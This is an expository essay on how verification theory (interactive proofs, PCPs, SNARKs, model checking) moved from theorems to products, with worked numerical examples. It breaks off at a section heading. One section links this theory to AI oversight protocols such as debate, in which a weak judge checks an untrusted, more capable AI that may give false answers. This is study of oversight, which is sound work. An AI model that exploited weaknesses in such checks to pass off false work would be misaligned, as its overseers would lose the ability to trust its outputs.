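# How long verification theory took to reach deployed systems, and what that suggests for AI oversight

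## What is being timed, and how a lag is measured

Verification theory is the part of computer science that studies how to check a computation or a design when redoing the work, or testing every case, would be impractical. One branch deals with proof systems, in which one computer proves to another that a result is correct. Theorists developed its foundations between 1985 and 1994, and cryptocurrencies and digital identity wallets now rely on techniques derived from that work. The other branch is model checking, an automatic search through every state that a design can reach. It dates from 1981, and chip makers and software companies later adopted it. Both branches took years or decades to reach products.

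AI safety researchers now draw on the same theory to study how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check, and some of their proposals come with theorems like those of the 1980s. The older history gives some idea of how long such proposals may take to matter, but only if one specifies which two events mark the start and end of the lag.

### A weak computer checking a strong one

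In 1991 the theorists László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy described a single reliable PC monitoring "a herd of supercomputers" that run powerful but unreliable software. Walfish and Blumberg's *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* applies this idea to cloud computing. A graduate student can rent a hundred machines for twelve hours to analyse genome data, but a hardware fault, a misconfiguration or a dishonest operator may corrupt the answer. Running the job twice on different machines helps only if they do not fail in the same way, and auditing a small sample of the outputs helps only if errors are fairly common. Verifiable computation is a more ambitious approach in which the untrusted machine returns its result with a proof of correctness that takes little computation to check.

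For one task, the check is simple enough to do by hand, and *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) uses it as a first example. The strong computer multiplies two n-by-n grids of numbers, A and B, and returns a grid C. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications, but Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in 1977 that checking the answer takes only about n². The weak computer picks a random number r and forms the list x = (1, r, r², …, rⁿ⁻¹). It multiplies C by x, then separately multiplies B by x and A by that result. If C is right, the two outcomes always agree.

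Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the strong computer returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With r = 2, the list x is (1, 2). Multiplying C by x gives (63, 145), while multiplying B by x and then A by the result gives (63, 143), so the check detects the error. It would miss this error only if r were 0, because that multiplies the faulty entry by zero.

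In general, r is drawn from the whole numbers below some prime p, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by p. A wrong answer passes the check for at most n − 1 of the p possible values of r. With grids of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers and a prime just above a million, the chance of missing a wrong answer is less than one in a thousand. The check takes about three million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method, and repeating it with a newly drawn r lowers the chance of error to below one in a million.

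Many computations have no obvious shortcut of this kind. The theorems about proof systems supply one for very large classes of them.

### The vocabulary of proof systems

The prover is the powerful, untrusted party that claims a result and tries to convince the verifier of it. The verifier is the weaker party that checks the claim, using far less work than it takes to produce the result. In the example above, the prover is the machine that returned C.

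Soundness is the guarantee that the verifier accepts a false claim only with small probability, however hard the prover tries to cheat. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim.

An interactive proof is a conversation in which a verifier asks random questions and comes to accept true claims but almost never false ones. Thaler describes a business that stores its data with a cloud provider and keeps only a small secret summary. When the provider returns an answer, the business sends a series of challenges. The provider cannot predict the next challenge, so an early lie becomes hard to sustain. A transcript would not convince an outsider, who cannot tell whether the provider knew the questions in advance.

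In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. Suppose Alice has published a scrambled form of her password and wants to show Bob that she published it. She could send him the password, but he could then impersonate her. A zero-knowledge proof convinces him that she knows the password and gives him nothing he can reuse.

A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, is a written proof encoded so that reading a few random places reveals an error with good probability. Thaler compares the verifier to a lazy journal referee who reads only a few words of a submission. This can work because a suitable encoding makes a small error change many places. For example, the lists (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0) differ in one place out of three. We can encode them by treating them as the formulas 2 + x + x² and 2 + x, then listing the value of each at x = 0, 1, …, 10, keeping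 only remainders after division by 11. The two new lists differ in ten places out of eleven, so checking one random place will probably tell them apart.

An argument is a proof system that is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Convincing "proofs" of false claims exist, but a prover would have to break a cryptographic code to find one. This weaker guarantee allows much shorter proofs.

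A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a short argument, sent as one message and quick to check, that a computation was done correctly. "Of knowledge" means that the prover must know the evidence behind the claim, such as Alice's password. Definitions of "succinct" vary a little. In the technical documentation of Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses SNARKs, it refers to the length of the proof, which may grow only very slowly as the computation gets larger.

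### Model checking and specifications

The proof systems above check one run of a computation, while model checking covers every run a design allows. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states and the steps between them, and a program explores every state the system can reach to test whether a stated property always holds. If the property fails, the program normally returns a counterexample, a step-by-step route to the failure. *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by the method's founders, Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, reports that some engineers use the method for the counterexamples alone.

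The stated property is part of a specification, which defines precisely what a system is supposed to do. A typical property is that two programs sharing a record must never change it at the same time. Software can test whether the requirements in a specification contradict each other. It is harder to tell whether the specification leaves out something important, and Sifakis writes in the lecture that there is no consensus even on what completeness would mean. A design can therefore pass every check and still misbehave in a way that nobody thought to forbid. Proof systems have the same limit, since a SNARK can show that a program ran exactly as written even if the program has bugs.

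### From provers to AI systems

An oversight protocol is a set of rules by which a weaker judge supervises the output of a stronger AI system. In the best-known protocol, debate, two AI systems argue opposing answers before the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls debate the leading protocol of its kind. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes oversight directly in terms of a proof system, with a powerful AI model as the untrusted prover and a person or a weaker model as the verifier.

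*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that resembles the matrix check. An AI system, Alice, defends a scientific claim that counts as true if most published papers on the subject support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If no majority exists, Alice has misdescribed at least one sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those listed as supporting the claim. An opposing system, Bob, who picks one of the listed papers at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false statement, and a few repetitions make detection likely. The human judge only has to look at the papers Bob picks.

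The last step differs from the classical setting because somebody has to decide whether a paper supports the claim. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, illustrate this with legal contracts, where whether a passage is right depends on human judgment. Classical proof systems assume a computation with an exact mathematical description. Theorists therefore treat human judgment as an oracle, a source of answers that a computation can consult but not look inside. A theorem relativizes if it remains true whatever oracle the computation can consult, and the best-known theorem about interactive proofs does not relativize.

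### Five milestones

A lag is the number of years between two named milestones. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, who timed the route from medical research to treatment, wanted milestones with an unambiguous date, a real bearing on the delay, and a trace in records that are generally available. Five milestones suit verification methods:

1. First theorem or algorithm. Someone publishes the idea with a proof that it works, whatever it would cost to run.
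2. First method whose cost is feasible in principle. On paper, a real machine could do the work.
3. Working prototype with measurements. Someone has built it, run it and published the costs.
4. First use in a product. People outside the research project depend on it.
5. Routine use. The organisations that the method suits apply it as a matter of course.

Some of these can coincide, when the first published algorithm is already fast enough to run on small cases. Feasibility in principle is the hardest to date, because it depends on someone's judgment of an estimate. Dating routine use requires choosing a population and the share of it that must have adopted the technology. A 1985 study of software technologies by Samuel Redwine and William Riddle used two thresholds for popularity, 40% and 70% of the community. Pfleeger (1999), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software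 Engineering*, objects that many tools suit only some developers, and counts only those developers.

The measured lag can depend more on which milestones are chosen than on anything that happened between them. For example, a warehouse might use a hypothetical technique, the stock proof, to show an auditor that its inventory total is right without a recount.

| Milestone | Year | Invented event |
|---|---|---|
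| First theorem | 1970 | A mathematician proves that such a check exists |
| Feasible in principle | 1982 | A new method cuts the estimated computing time from centuries to days |
| Prototype | 1985 | A university team checks one warehouse's records and publishes the running times |
| First product | 1988 | An accounting firm sells the check |
| Routine use | 2000 | Most large auditors run it every year |

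The lag is 3 years from prototype to product, 15 from theorem to prototype, and 30 from theorem to routine use, so an enthusiast and a sceptic could both quote accurate figures that differ by a factor of ten. Prototype to routine use also took 15 years, and a reader who saw only the two 15-year figures might think they confirm each other, although they measure different intervals.

That mistake has occurred in medical research. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on the delay between research and practice and found few that were comparable. Three studies had each arrived at 17 years. One measured the time from original research to implementation, another measured from drug discovery to sale, and the third followed chains of citations between papers on the care of newborns. The agreement was a coincidence, yet the figure is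 now commonly cited in policy debate, as *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* notes.

Moving one endpoint within a single history can change the measured lag just as much. Hanney and colleagues counted 26 years from the discovery that smoking causes illness to a British ban on television advertising, and 54 years to a wider ban. For software, Pfleeger reports Redwine and Riddle's average of 17 years from when a concept was formulated to when it could spread widely. Counting from when the technology had been developed to when it was widely available gives 7.5 years.

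Counting only successful ideas also biases the measured lag, whatever endpoints are chosen. Several of the medical studies started from treatments in use and worked backwards to the research. Ideas that never reached practice have no lag to measure, so an average over the successes makes the wait look shorter and more certain than it was for someone at the start.

### What each kind of evidence can date

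A theorem can be used to date an idea, but theorists often present a result at a conference long before the journal version appears. For the main PCP papers, the two dates are 1992 and 1998. The earlier date is the better choice for a milestone about when an idea became public. A theorem may also show how the work required grows with the size of the problem, but this isn't enough to determine a running time. By Thaler's account, straightforward implementations of the early theory would have taken the prover trillions of years on even very short computations.

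A benchmark shows how much computation a system needed at a particular time, for one task on one kind of machine. Walfish and Blumberg compared the systems of their day on multiplying 128 by 128 grids of numbers. Their chart of the computation needed for checking leaves out the verifier's setup, which was often the largest part of its work, and the figures for two systems are extrapolations. They acknowledged that the systems were not ready for practical use and called them "basically toys". Results from AI oversight experiments are limited in the same way, because each experiment tests a protocol with particular models and a particular judge, and newer models can change the result.

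A deployment record, such as a release note or a product launch, shows that a technique was in use by a certain date. Companies do not announce everything they run, so use may have begun before the first recorded date. Publications can also appear well after the events they describe. For the drug olanzapine, Hanney and colleagues had to take evidence of the animal tests from a later patent case.

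A single launch also doesn't show that use is routine. Historians mostly depend on practitioners and inventors to report routine use, and their reports can disagree within a few pages. In the lecture by Emerson and colleagues, written 28 years after the founding papers, Emerson states that verification by model checking "is now done routinely on a widespread basis". Moshe Vardi, who edited the magazine and introduced the lecture, wrote that many major companies "are beginning to use" it. The fifth milestone had already passed by Emerson's account but was still some way off by Vardi's.

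An incident report about a flaw in a running system can show how long users relied on a guarantee they did not have, measured from the system's launch to the flaw's discovery. This can happen even when the theorem is correct, because the theorem covers a protocol on paper, and a product adds code, settings and an operating environment. For example, the Zcash documentation warns that someone who did not create a valid proof can potentially replay it, so the system around the proof has to prevent that. A lack of reported flaws is weaker evidence of security than it looks, because there may be flaws that nobody has found yet.

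## The theorems of 1985 to 1994, and why nobody could run them

Two papers at one conference in 1985 changed what computer scientists count as a proof. A conventional proof is a text that a reader can check alone. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, added proofs that can be "explained in class", where listeners ask questions at the crucial points. Babai and Moran (1988), expanding László Babai's paper from that conference, described a proof as "a process of convincing a distrustful party". Their prover is Merlin, who has supernatural intellectual powers, and their verifier is King Arthur, who distrusts him and has little time.

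### Questions, secrets and separate rooms

An example from Goldwasser and colleagues shows how questions help. It uses arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. If that number is 7, the squares are 1, 2 and 4, while 3, 5 and 6 are not squares. Suppose a prover claims that 3 is not a square. The verifier secretly picks a number r from 1 to 6, tosses a coin to decide whether to send r² or 3r², and asks the prover which one it sent. The prover can always tell, because r² is always 1, 2 or 4 and 3r² is always 3, 5 or 6. If the prover made the same claim about 2, which is a square, r² and 2r² would both be 1, 2 or 4 with equal chances, so the prover could only guess. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million.

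The squares for 7 are easy to list, but nobody knew a fast way to recognise the squares for a divisor hundreds of digits long without knowing its prime factors. This difficulty doesn't matter under the definition, because Goldwasser and colleagues gave the prover "infinite power" and required only that the verifier's work be easy.

An honest verifier learns nothing from the answers, because it already knows the result of its own coin flip. A dishonest one could send some other number and learn whether that number is a square. Goldwasser and colleagues prevented this by making the verifier first show that it knows how it produced the number, which gave them a zero-knowledge proof. They wanted such proofs for cryptography, and pointed to an existing protocol in which nobody had managed to prove that one party could not cheat. Babai had a less practical aim, which was to classify how hard certain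 problems about groups of matrices are.

Interaction is inconvenient for anyone who wants to publish a proof, and in 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to remove it. As zkSecurity, a firm that audits cryptographic software, describes in its history of the field, the prover applies a hash function to its message and uses the result in place of the verifier's random challenge. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any message into a short, unpredictable number. The prover cannot tailor a message to the challenge, because changing the message also changes the challenge. This works for any protocol in which the verifier makes its random choices openly, as Babai's Arthur does.

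The drawback is that a cheating prover can now make attempts in private and discard the failures. If one attempt in fifty succeeds, it needs only about fifty, so the range of possible challenges has to be enormous.

Fiat and Shamir designed their method for proving identity and signing messages, and it soon required little enough computation to run on smart cards. The prover already holds a secret, such as the square root of a published number, so it can answer a challenge with only a few multiplications and doesn't need extraordinary computing power. The computing demands that held back the rest of the theory arise when the claim is about an arbitrary computation.

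The earliest zero-knowledge proofs covered only problems in number theory. In 1986, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* extended them to all of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The result assumes that secure encryption exists. In the protocol, the prover claims to know how to colour a network of points with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In each round, the prover shuffles the three colours at random and sends the colour of every point in encrypted form. The verifier picks one line, and the prover unlocks the colours at its two ends. Because the colours are reshuffled each round, the verifier sees only two different random colours and learns nothing about the colouring.

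If no valid colouring exists, at least one line must join two points of the same colour. In a network with 1,000 lines, a round may therefore have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the cheat, and reducing the risk of missing it to below one in a thousand takes about 7,000 rounds. Proving something else this way, such as knowledge of a password, requires first translating the claim into a colouring problem, which usually produces a much larger network. The theorem showed that zero-knowledge proofs were possible for a vast range of claims, but it gave no efficient way to prove most of them.

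In 1988 Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson proposed a model in which a verifier questions several provers who cannot communicate with each other. They showed that two provers are always enough, and that every problem in NP has a zero-knowledge proof in this model without any assumption about encryption. In practice, someone would have to guarantee that the provers could not communicate. In his 1990 memoir *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, Babai calls the model "somewhat esoteric" and recalls doubts about its relevance. The model nevertheless led to the largest advance of the period.

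### December 1989

A prover can show that a network has a three-colouring by displaying one. Showing that no three-colouring exists is much harder, because the obvious proof is to check every possible colouring. Most theorists believed that interactive proofs could not establish claims of this kind. Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had constructed an oracle relative to which interactive proofs cannot do so.

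On 27 November 1989 Noam Nisan e-mailed a few colleagues a multi-prover protocol for the permanent, a number computed from a square grid. The permanent can count the ways to pair up two groups of people so that everyone gets a partner they are willing to work with. For a 20 by 20 grid, it is defined as a sum of more than two billion billion products. On 13 December Nisan, Carsten Lund, Fortnow and Howard Karloff announced a protocol that needed only one prover. Earlier theorems had shown that the permanent is at least as hard as many other problems, including the claims that no solution exists, so all of these now had interactive proofs too.

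Babai guesses that at least a dozen people then raced to find the limit of the method. Adi Shamir won on 26 December, proving in *IP = PSPACE* (1990) that interactive proofs cover exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding which player can force a win in a board game of limited length. Three weeks later, Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that interactive proofs with two separated provers also cover problems whose solutions may be exponentially long.

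Shamir's conference talk followed in October 1990 and the journal article in 1992. The proofs contradicted what the Fortnow and Sipser oracle result had suggested. They do not relativize, because the new technique uses the inner structure of the computation, which an oracle hides.

### Turning a computation into polynomials

The technique replaces logic with arithmetic, using 1 for true and 0 for false. "A and B" becomes the product AB, and "not A" becomes 1 − A. The formula "x or y" means "not (not x and not y)", so it becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which simplifies to x + y − xy. This equals 0 when x and y are both false, and 1 for the other three combinations. Adding up all four values gives 3, the number of ways to make the formula true. The claim that a formula has no solution therefore becomes the claim that its sum is zero.

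A running program can be treated similarly. A computer's circuits consist of simple gates, and a transcript of the run lists the value that each gate produced. If a gate should output c = "a and b", then c − ab is zero when the gate worked correctly. If a and b are both 1 but the transcript gives c as 0, then c − ab is −1. Squaring this quantity for every gate and adding up the squares gives a total that is zero only if the whole transcript is correct. A million gates can be numbered with 20 binary digits, so the total is a sum over 20 variables that each take the value 0 or 1.

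Polynomials help because they also have values when x is 5 or 7, where a logical formula makes no sense. A verifier can therefore test a random point, where two different low-degree polynomials (ones with no high powers) will probably disagree, as with the encoded lists described earlier.

Shamir also had to stop the polynomial's degree from growing too large. A statement about a game has the form "I have a move such that, for every reply, I have a move…", and each "for every" doubles the degree. After 30 of them, the degree has grown a billionfold, and the polynomial is too long for the verifier to read. Shamir kept the degree low by repeatedly giving the variables new names.

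### The sum-check protocol with numbers

*Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) gives the original version, for permanents. The version for sums, now called the sum-check protocol, is simpler. For example, g(x, y) = x + 2xy gives one point when x is true and two more when x and y are both true. Its values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the true sum is 4. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by the prime 101. The prime must be larger than any possible total, or two different totals could leave the same remainder.

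1. The prover claims that the sum is 4. It leaves the first variable open, adds up over the second, and sends the result, g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X + 3X = 4X.
2. The verifier adds the values of 4X at 0 and 1 and gets 0 + 4 = 4, which matches the claim. It then picks a random challenge, say 5. At this point 4X is 20, so the prover is now committed to the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 20.
3. The prover sends g(5, Y) = 5 + 10Y.
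4. The verifier adds the values at 0 and 1 and gets 5 + 15 = 20, which matches again. It picks a second challenge, say 7, where 5 + 10Y is 75.
5. The verifier works out g(5, 7) for itself. It is 5 + 2 × 5 × 7 = 75, so the verifier accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 6. If it sends the true polynomial, 4X, the verifier finds 0 + 4 = 4 and rejects. The prover therefore has to send a false polynomial, such as 6X, which passes because 0 + 6 = 6. The challenge 5 turns this into the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 30. The true sum is 20, so the prover has to send another false polynomial, such as 5 + 20Y, which passes because 5 + 25 = 30. The challenge 7 gives 145, which is 44 modulo 101. The verifier computes g(5, 7), gets 75 instead of 44, and rejects.

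The prover would have escaped detection if the first challenge had been 0. At X = 0, 6X and 4X are both 0, so the new claim would have been true and the prover could have passed the remaining checks by answering honestly. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at most one of the 101 possible challenges in each round lets the prover escape this way. With two rounds, the chance of escape is at most 2/101, or about 2%.

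Two different polynomials of degree d agree in at most d places. With m variables and challenges drawn from a set of N numbers, a false claim passes the check with probability at most dm/N. For 20 variables, degree 3 and N a prime just above a billion, that probability is less than 60 in a billion.

With two variables, the verifier could have added the four numbers itself just as easily. The protocol helps when there are more variables, because each one adds a single round for the verifier but doubles the number of terms in the sum. With 100 variables, the verifier checks 100 short polynomials and evaluates g once. A prover that adds up every term has more than 10³⁰ to add, which would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion additions a second.

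### From a conversation to a written proof

*Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) replaced the live prover with a large table, written beforehand, of every answer the sum-check prover might have to give. The verifier picks its random challenges as before and looks up the entries it needs. Because the table is fixed in advance, its entries cannot depend on which challenges the verifier picks.

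Someone preparing a false table could fill it with values that don't come from any low-degree polynomial, which would make the argument about crossing lines inapplicable. So the verifier samples the table along random lines and tests whether the values fit a low-degree polynomial. The input must also be encoded with an error-spreading code, or the verifier could accept a correct proof of a slightly different claim.

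The 1991 paper has an explicitly practical aim. It describes a "Solver" who competes in the open market to serve a user, and a tiny "Checker" that is the only part anyone needs to trust. One Checker would work for all problems, so a manufacturer could build it into hardware. The paper also aims to limit the length of the proof. One of its examples is the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages. It remarks that squaring this length, which would give 225 million pages, "would seem too much". The paper's method turns a proof of length N into one of length N^(1+ε), where ε can be any number above zero. Earlier techniques lengthened proofs much more.

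The checking time grows only as a power of the logarithm of N, but that power rises as ε shrinks. The base-two logarithm of a trillion is about 40, so checking a computation of a trillion steps takes about 64,000 steps if the power is 3. If the power is 10, the check takes about ten thousand trillion steps, and repeating the computation would be faster. The theorem does not specify the power, so it left open whether a real PC could check anything this way.

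The PCP theorem followed in 1992. *Probabilistic checking of proofs* (Arora and Safra, 1998), first presented that year, showed that a verifier can check a proof of any claim in NP while reading fewer bits than the logarithm of the proof's length. A companion paper reduced this to a fixed number of bits, however long the proof, and later refinements brought the number down to three. The verifier also tosses few coins, which keeps the proof to a manageable length in theory. Twenty tosses, for instance, can select only about a million sets of places to read, so the proof needs to contain only those places.

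Theorists valued the result mainly because it implied that for many problems even finding an approximate answer is as hard as finding the best one. Most work on PCPs in the following years pursued this connection to approximation.

### Short arguments

A PCP lets the verifier read very little of the proof, but someone still has to store all of it. If the prover stores it and reports entries on request, it can invent answers to suit the questions. Kilian solved this in 1992 with a tree of hashes. The prover hashes neighbouring pairs of entries, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one short value, the root, remains. It sends the root to the verifier, who only then names the entries to inspect. The prover returns those entries along with the hashes the verifier needs to recompute the root. To change an entry after sending the root, the prover would have to find two inputs with the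 same hash, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

The tree for a proof of about a billion bits has 30 levels. Opening one bit takes 30 hashes, or about a kilobyte with 256-bit hashes, while the full proof is 125 megabytes. Nitulescu, in *zk-SNARKs*, counts four messages in the whole exchange.

Kilian's protocol is an argument, because a prover with unlimited computing power could find matching hashes and cheat. This weakness is worth accepting because, as Nitulescu explains, theorists have strong evidence that a proof sound against every possible prover cannot be much shorter than the evidence behind the claim.

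Silvio Micali removed the interaction in 1994 by applying Fiat and Shamir's idea to Kilian's protocol. The prover hashes the root and uses the result to determine which places to open, so it can send everything in a single message that anyone can check later. zkSecurity suggests that this could count as the first SNARK, years before the term existed. The security proof assumes that the hash function's outputs are perfectly random, which isn't true of any real hash function, and careless use of the hashing step later led to flaws in deployed systems.

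By 1994, a verifier could in theory check an enormous computation from one short message, but the prover still had to construct the entire PCP before hashing it.

### What running them would have cost

Walfish and Blumberg report that the early interactive proofs required exponential time from the prover, as in the example with 100 variables, and did not appear to save the verifier any work either. The problem with PCPs was the size of the proof. A direct implementation would have needed more bits of storage than there are atoms in the universe. Walfish and Blumberg describe the time it would take as "thousands of years" in one passage and "longer than the age of the universe" in another. These figures differ by a factor of at least a million, so they are better read as a way of conveying that the task was hopeless than as estimates.

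The protocols were impractical partly because they required translating one problem into another, which could make it much larger. Babai illustrates this, perhaps unintentionally, with a story in which Merlin must convince King Arthur that 150 quarrelsome knights cannot be seated at a round table so that neighbours get along. Merlin uses the protocol for permanents, but the grid that encodes the seating problem has 103,680,300 rows. Complexity theorists count this translation as efficient because the size of the grid grows only as a fixed power of the number of knights. Merlin can find the permanent of a grid that large, but no real computer could.

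A lack of interest in applications does not fully explain the costs, because some researchers had practical uses in mind. Walfish and Blumberg write that the foundations of the field "really had nothing to do with practice", which fits Babai's work on matrix groups and most of the work on PCPs. But Fiat and Shamir designed their schemes for identification and signatures. Lund and colleagues credit their central idea to papers on programs that test and correct their own results, and they show how their protocol can check a program that computes permanents. The 1991 paper was about checking untrusted machines, as Walfish and Blumberg acknowledge.

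The aim of checking other people's computers was in print by 1991, but the method was not yet practical. Fiat and Shamir's schemes were practical from the start because the prover had little to do. For general computations, nobody had yet found a prover whose work stayed in reasonable proportion to the computation. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum took up that problem in 2008 and designed an interactive proof in which the prover also runs in polynomial time. They named the 1991 paper, Kilian and Micali as their predecessors.

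## Prototypes and benchmarks, 2007 to 2015

Between 2007 and 2013 theorists reduced the prover's work to a feasible level, and several research groups turned the results into working software. By 2015 a computer could check some calculations in about 10 milliseconds. But with the general-purpose systems, proving the answer correct could take tens of thousands of times as long as the calculation.

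### A prover without magic

In *Delegating Computation*, the full version of their 2008 paper, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) replace Merlin with a "muggle", J. K. Rowling's word for a person without magical powers. One use they had in mind was SETI@home, a project in which volunteers' computers search radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. A dishonest volunteer could report finding nothing without having looked. Another use was for a sensor too weak to check the digital signature on an access card without help from a larger computer.

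Earlier interactive proofs turned a whole computation into one algebraic expression, which made the prover's work infeasible even for easy computations. The 2008 protocol instead works through the computation layer by layer, with the inputs at the bottom and the output at the top. Each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below.

1. The prover claims a value for the output.
2. The two parties run the sum-check protocol, which turns this claim into claims about two random places in an encoded list of the values one layer down.
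3. They merge the two claims into one. The prover states the encoded values along the line through both places, and the verifier picks a random point on that line.
4. They repeat this for every layer until the claim concerns the inputs. The verifier knows the inputs, so it can encode them and check the claim alone.

If the output is wrong, each step almost certainly produces another false claim, and the verifier discovers the error at the bottom.

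The saving comes from the shape of the circuit. *A hybrid architecture for interactive verifiable computation*, by Vu, Setty and colleagues, describes a version in which a layer of a million gates gives a sum over 60 variables. A circuit with 20 such layers has 20 million gates, but the verifier needs only about 1,200 rounds of sum-check. With a prime just above 10¹⁸, the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer is below 3 in 10¹⁵, however powerful the prover is.

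The verifier gains little when a computation is a long chain of steps, because every layer adds rounds. It must also determine how the gates connect without reading the whole circuit, which requires the connections to follow a regular pattern. If the circuit is irregular, the verifier can go through all the gates in advance, but it can use the results only once.

The theorem guaranteed only that the prover's work would grow as some fixed power of the circuit's size. In 2012 Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler built the first implementation and brought the prover's work close to that of running the circuit. According to Walfish and Blumberg, a refinement by Thaler in 2013 reduced the prover's work on some classes of computation to between 10 and 100 times that of an ordinary run. These systems were fast partly because they used no cryptography. Their main weakness was that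 they handled only a narrow range of computations. The 2012 system, for example, could not test whether one number is less than another.

### Committing to a proof that nobody writes down

Other researchers started from Kilian's argument, in which the prover writes out a whole PCP and hashes it. Thaler (2017) notes in *Linear PCPs and Succinct Arguments* that short PCPs tend to be complicated. The simple ones were exponentially long, but Ishai, Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky (2007) showed in *Efficient Arguments without Short PCPs* how to use one without writing it out.

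Their PCP is a table of answers to every possible question of one kind. The prover holds a list of numbers, and a question is another list of the same length. To answer, the prover multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the prover's list is (2, 3) and the question is (1, 5), the answer is 2 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 17. For a list of realistic length, the full table would be far too long to write out, but the prover can work out each answer when the verifier asks for it.

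The verifier first makes the prover commit to its list, so that the prover cannot change it to suit the questions. The following example keeps only remainders after division by 101.

1. The verifier encrypts a random question, (4, 7), using a method that lets the prover calculate with the hidden numbers. The prover returns an encrypted answer, which the verifier decrypts as 29.
2. The verifier openly sends the real question, (1, 5), together with (14, 57). The second list is (4, 7) plus 10 times (1, 5), but the prover doesn't know the multiplier.
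3. The prover answers 17 and 199, which becomes 98. The verifier computes 29 + 10 × 17, also gets 98, and accepts.

A prover that answered 18 to the real question would have to raise its other answer by exactly 10 to match. It can only guess that number, with about a 1% chance of success, and a larger prime makes the chance negligible.

To prove that a computation ran correctly, the prover lists every value in the transcript and the product of every pair of values. The list includes the products because checking a multiplication gate means comparing its output with the product of its inputs. *Zero-Knowledge and/or Succinct Proofs or Arguments*, a set of lecture slides, gives a complete check with three questions. Two test whether the products match the values, and the third tests a random combination of all the gate equations.

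A transcript with a million values has a trillion pairwise products. The verifier's questions are just as long, so preparing them saves work only if the verifier can reuse them for many runs.

In 2011 Setty, Blumberg and Walfish built a prototype for multiplying matrices, described in *Toward practical and unconditional verification of remote computations*. They believed it was the first efficient implementation to use PCP theory. For 100-by-100 matrices, the worst of their earlier designs would have needed more than 10³⁴ operations from the prover. The prototype needed about 1.2 billion, compared with a million multiplications for the schoolbook method.

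Much of the improvement came from changing how the group described the computation. Using gates that handle whole numbers instead of single bits reduced the prover's work by a factor of about 100 million. The group saved more time by checking many small pieces together and by replacing the slow encryption with a faster way of hiding the questions. They had not yet proved that this replacement, or their method of reusing questions, was secure, so part of the prototype's speed depended on heuristics.

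### One divisibility check for a whole circuit

*Quadratic Span Programs and Succinct NIZKs without PCPs*, by Gennaro, Gentry and colleagues, eliminated the pairwise products. In its encoding, one polynomial records the left inputs of all the multiplication gates, another records the right inputs, and a third records the outputs.

Take the computation (a + b) × (c × d) with inputs 1, 1, 3 and 4. Gate 1 multiplies 3 by 4 and gets 12, and gate 2 multiplies 2 by 12 and gets 24. The addition does not need a gate of its own. The three polynomials must give the values for gate 1 at x = 1 and those for gate 2 at x = 2:

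- The left inputs are 3 and 2, so L(x) = 4 − x.
- The right inputs are 4 and 12, so R(x) = 8x − 4.
- The outputs are 12 and 24, so O(x) = 12x.

If both gates worked correctly, L(x)R(x) − O(x) is zero at x = 1 and x = 2, so (x − 1)(x − 2) divides it exactly. Here L(x)R(x) − O(x) = −8x² + 24x − 16 = −8(x − 1)(x − 2), so the quotient is −8.

If the prover claims that the output is 25, O(x) becomes 13x − 1 and the difference becomes −8x² + 23x − 15. The difference is −1 at x = 2, so the division leaves a remainder.

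The prover supplies the quotient, so the verifier doesn't have to do the division. It only compares the two sides at a single secret number. If that number is 10, the honest prover's difference is −576, which equals −8 × 9 × 8. The dishonest prover's difference is −585, so the two sides don't match. As in the sum-check protocol, the prover doesn't know which number the verifier will test, so choosing another quotient would not help.

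A setup step publishes the powers of a secret number in a scrambled form that the prover can combine but not read. This replaces the verifier's questions, so the proof can be a single message. Anyone who learned the secret number could forge proofs, so other users must trust whoever ran the setup.

A method whose work grows with the square of the circuit's size takes on the order of a trillion steps for a million gates. With quadratic programs, the slowest part of the prover's work grows as the size times the square of its logarithm, which is about 400 million steps for the same circuit, before constant factors. The proof has seven group elements, compared with 42 in an earlier scheme by Jens Groth that required quadratic work.

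In exchange, the security proof needs a stronger assumption, that anyone who produces certain pairs of values must know how to build them from the published ones. Parno, Howell and colleagues acknowledge in *Pinocchio* that assumptions of this general class are hard to test and that some have turned out to be false. Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs had shown that efficient one-message arguments probably cannot avoid them.

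### Pinocchio and its compiler

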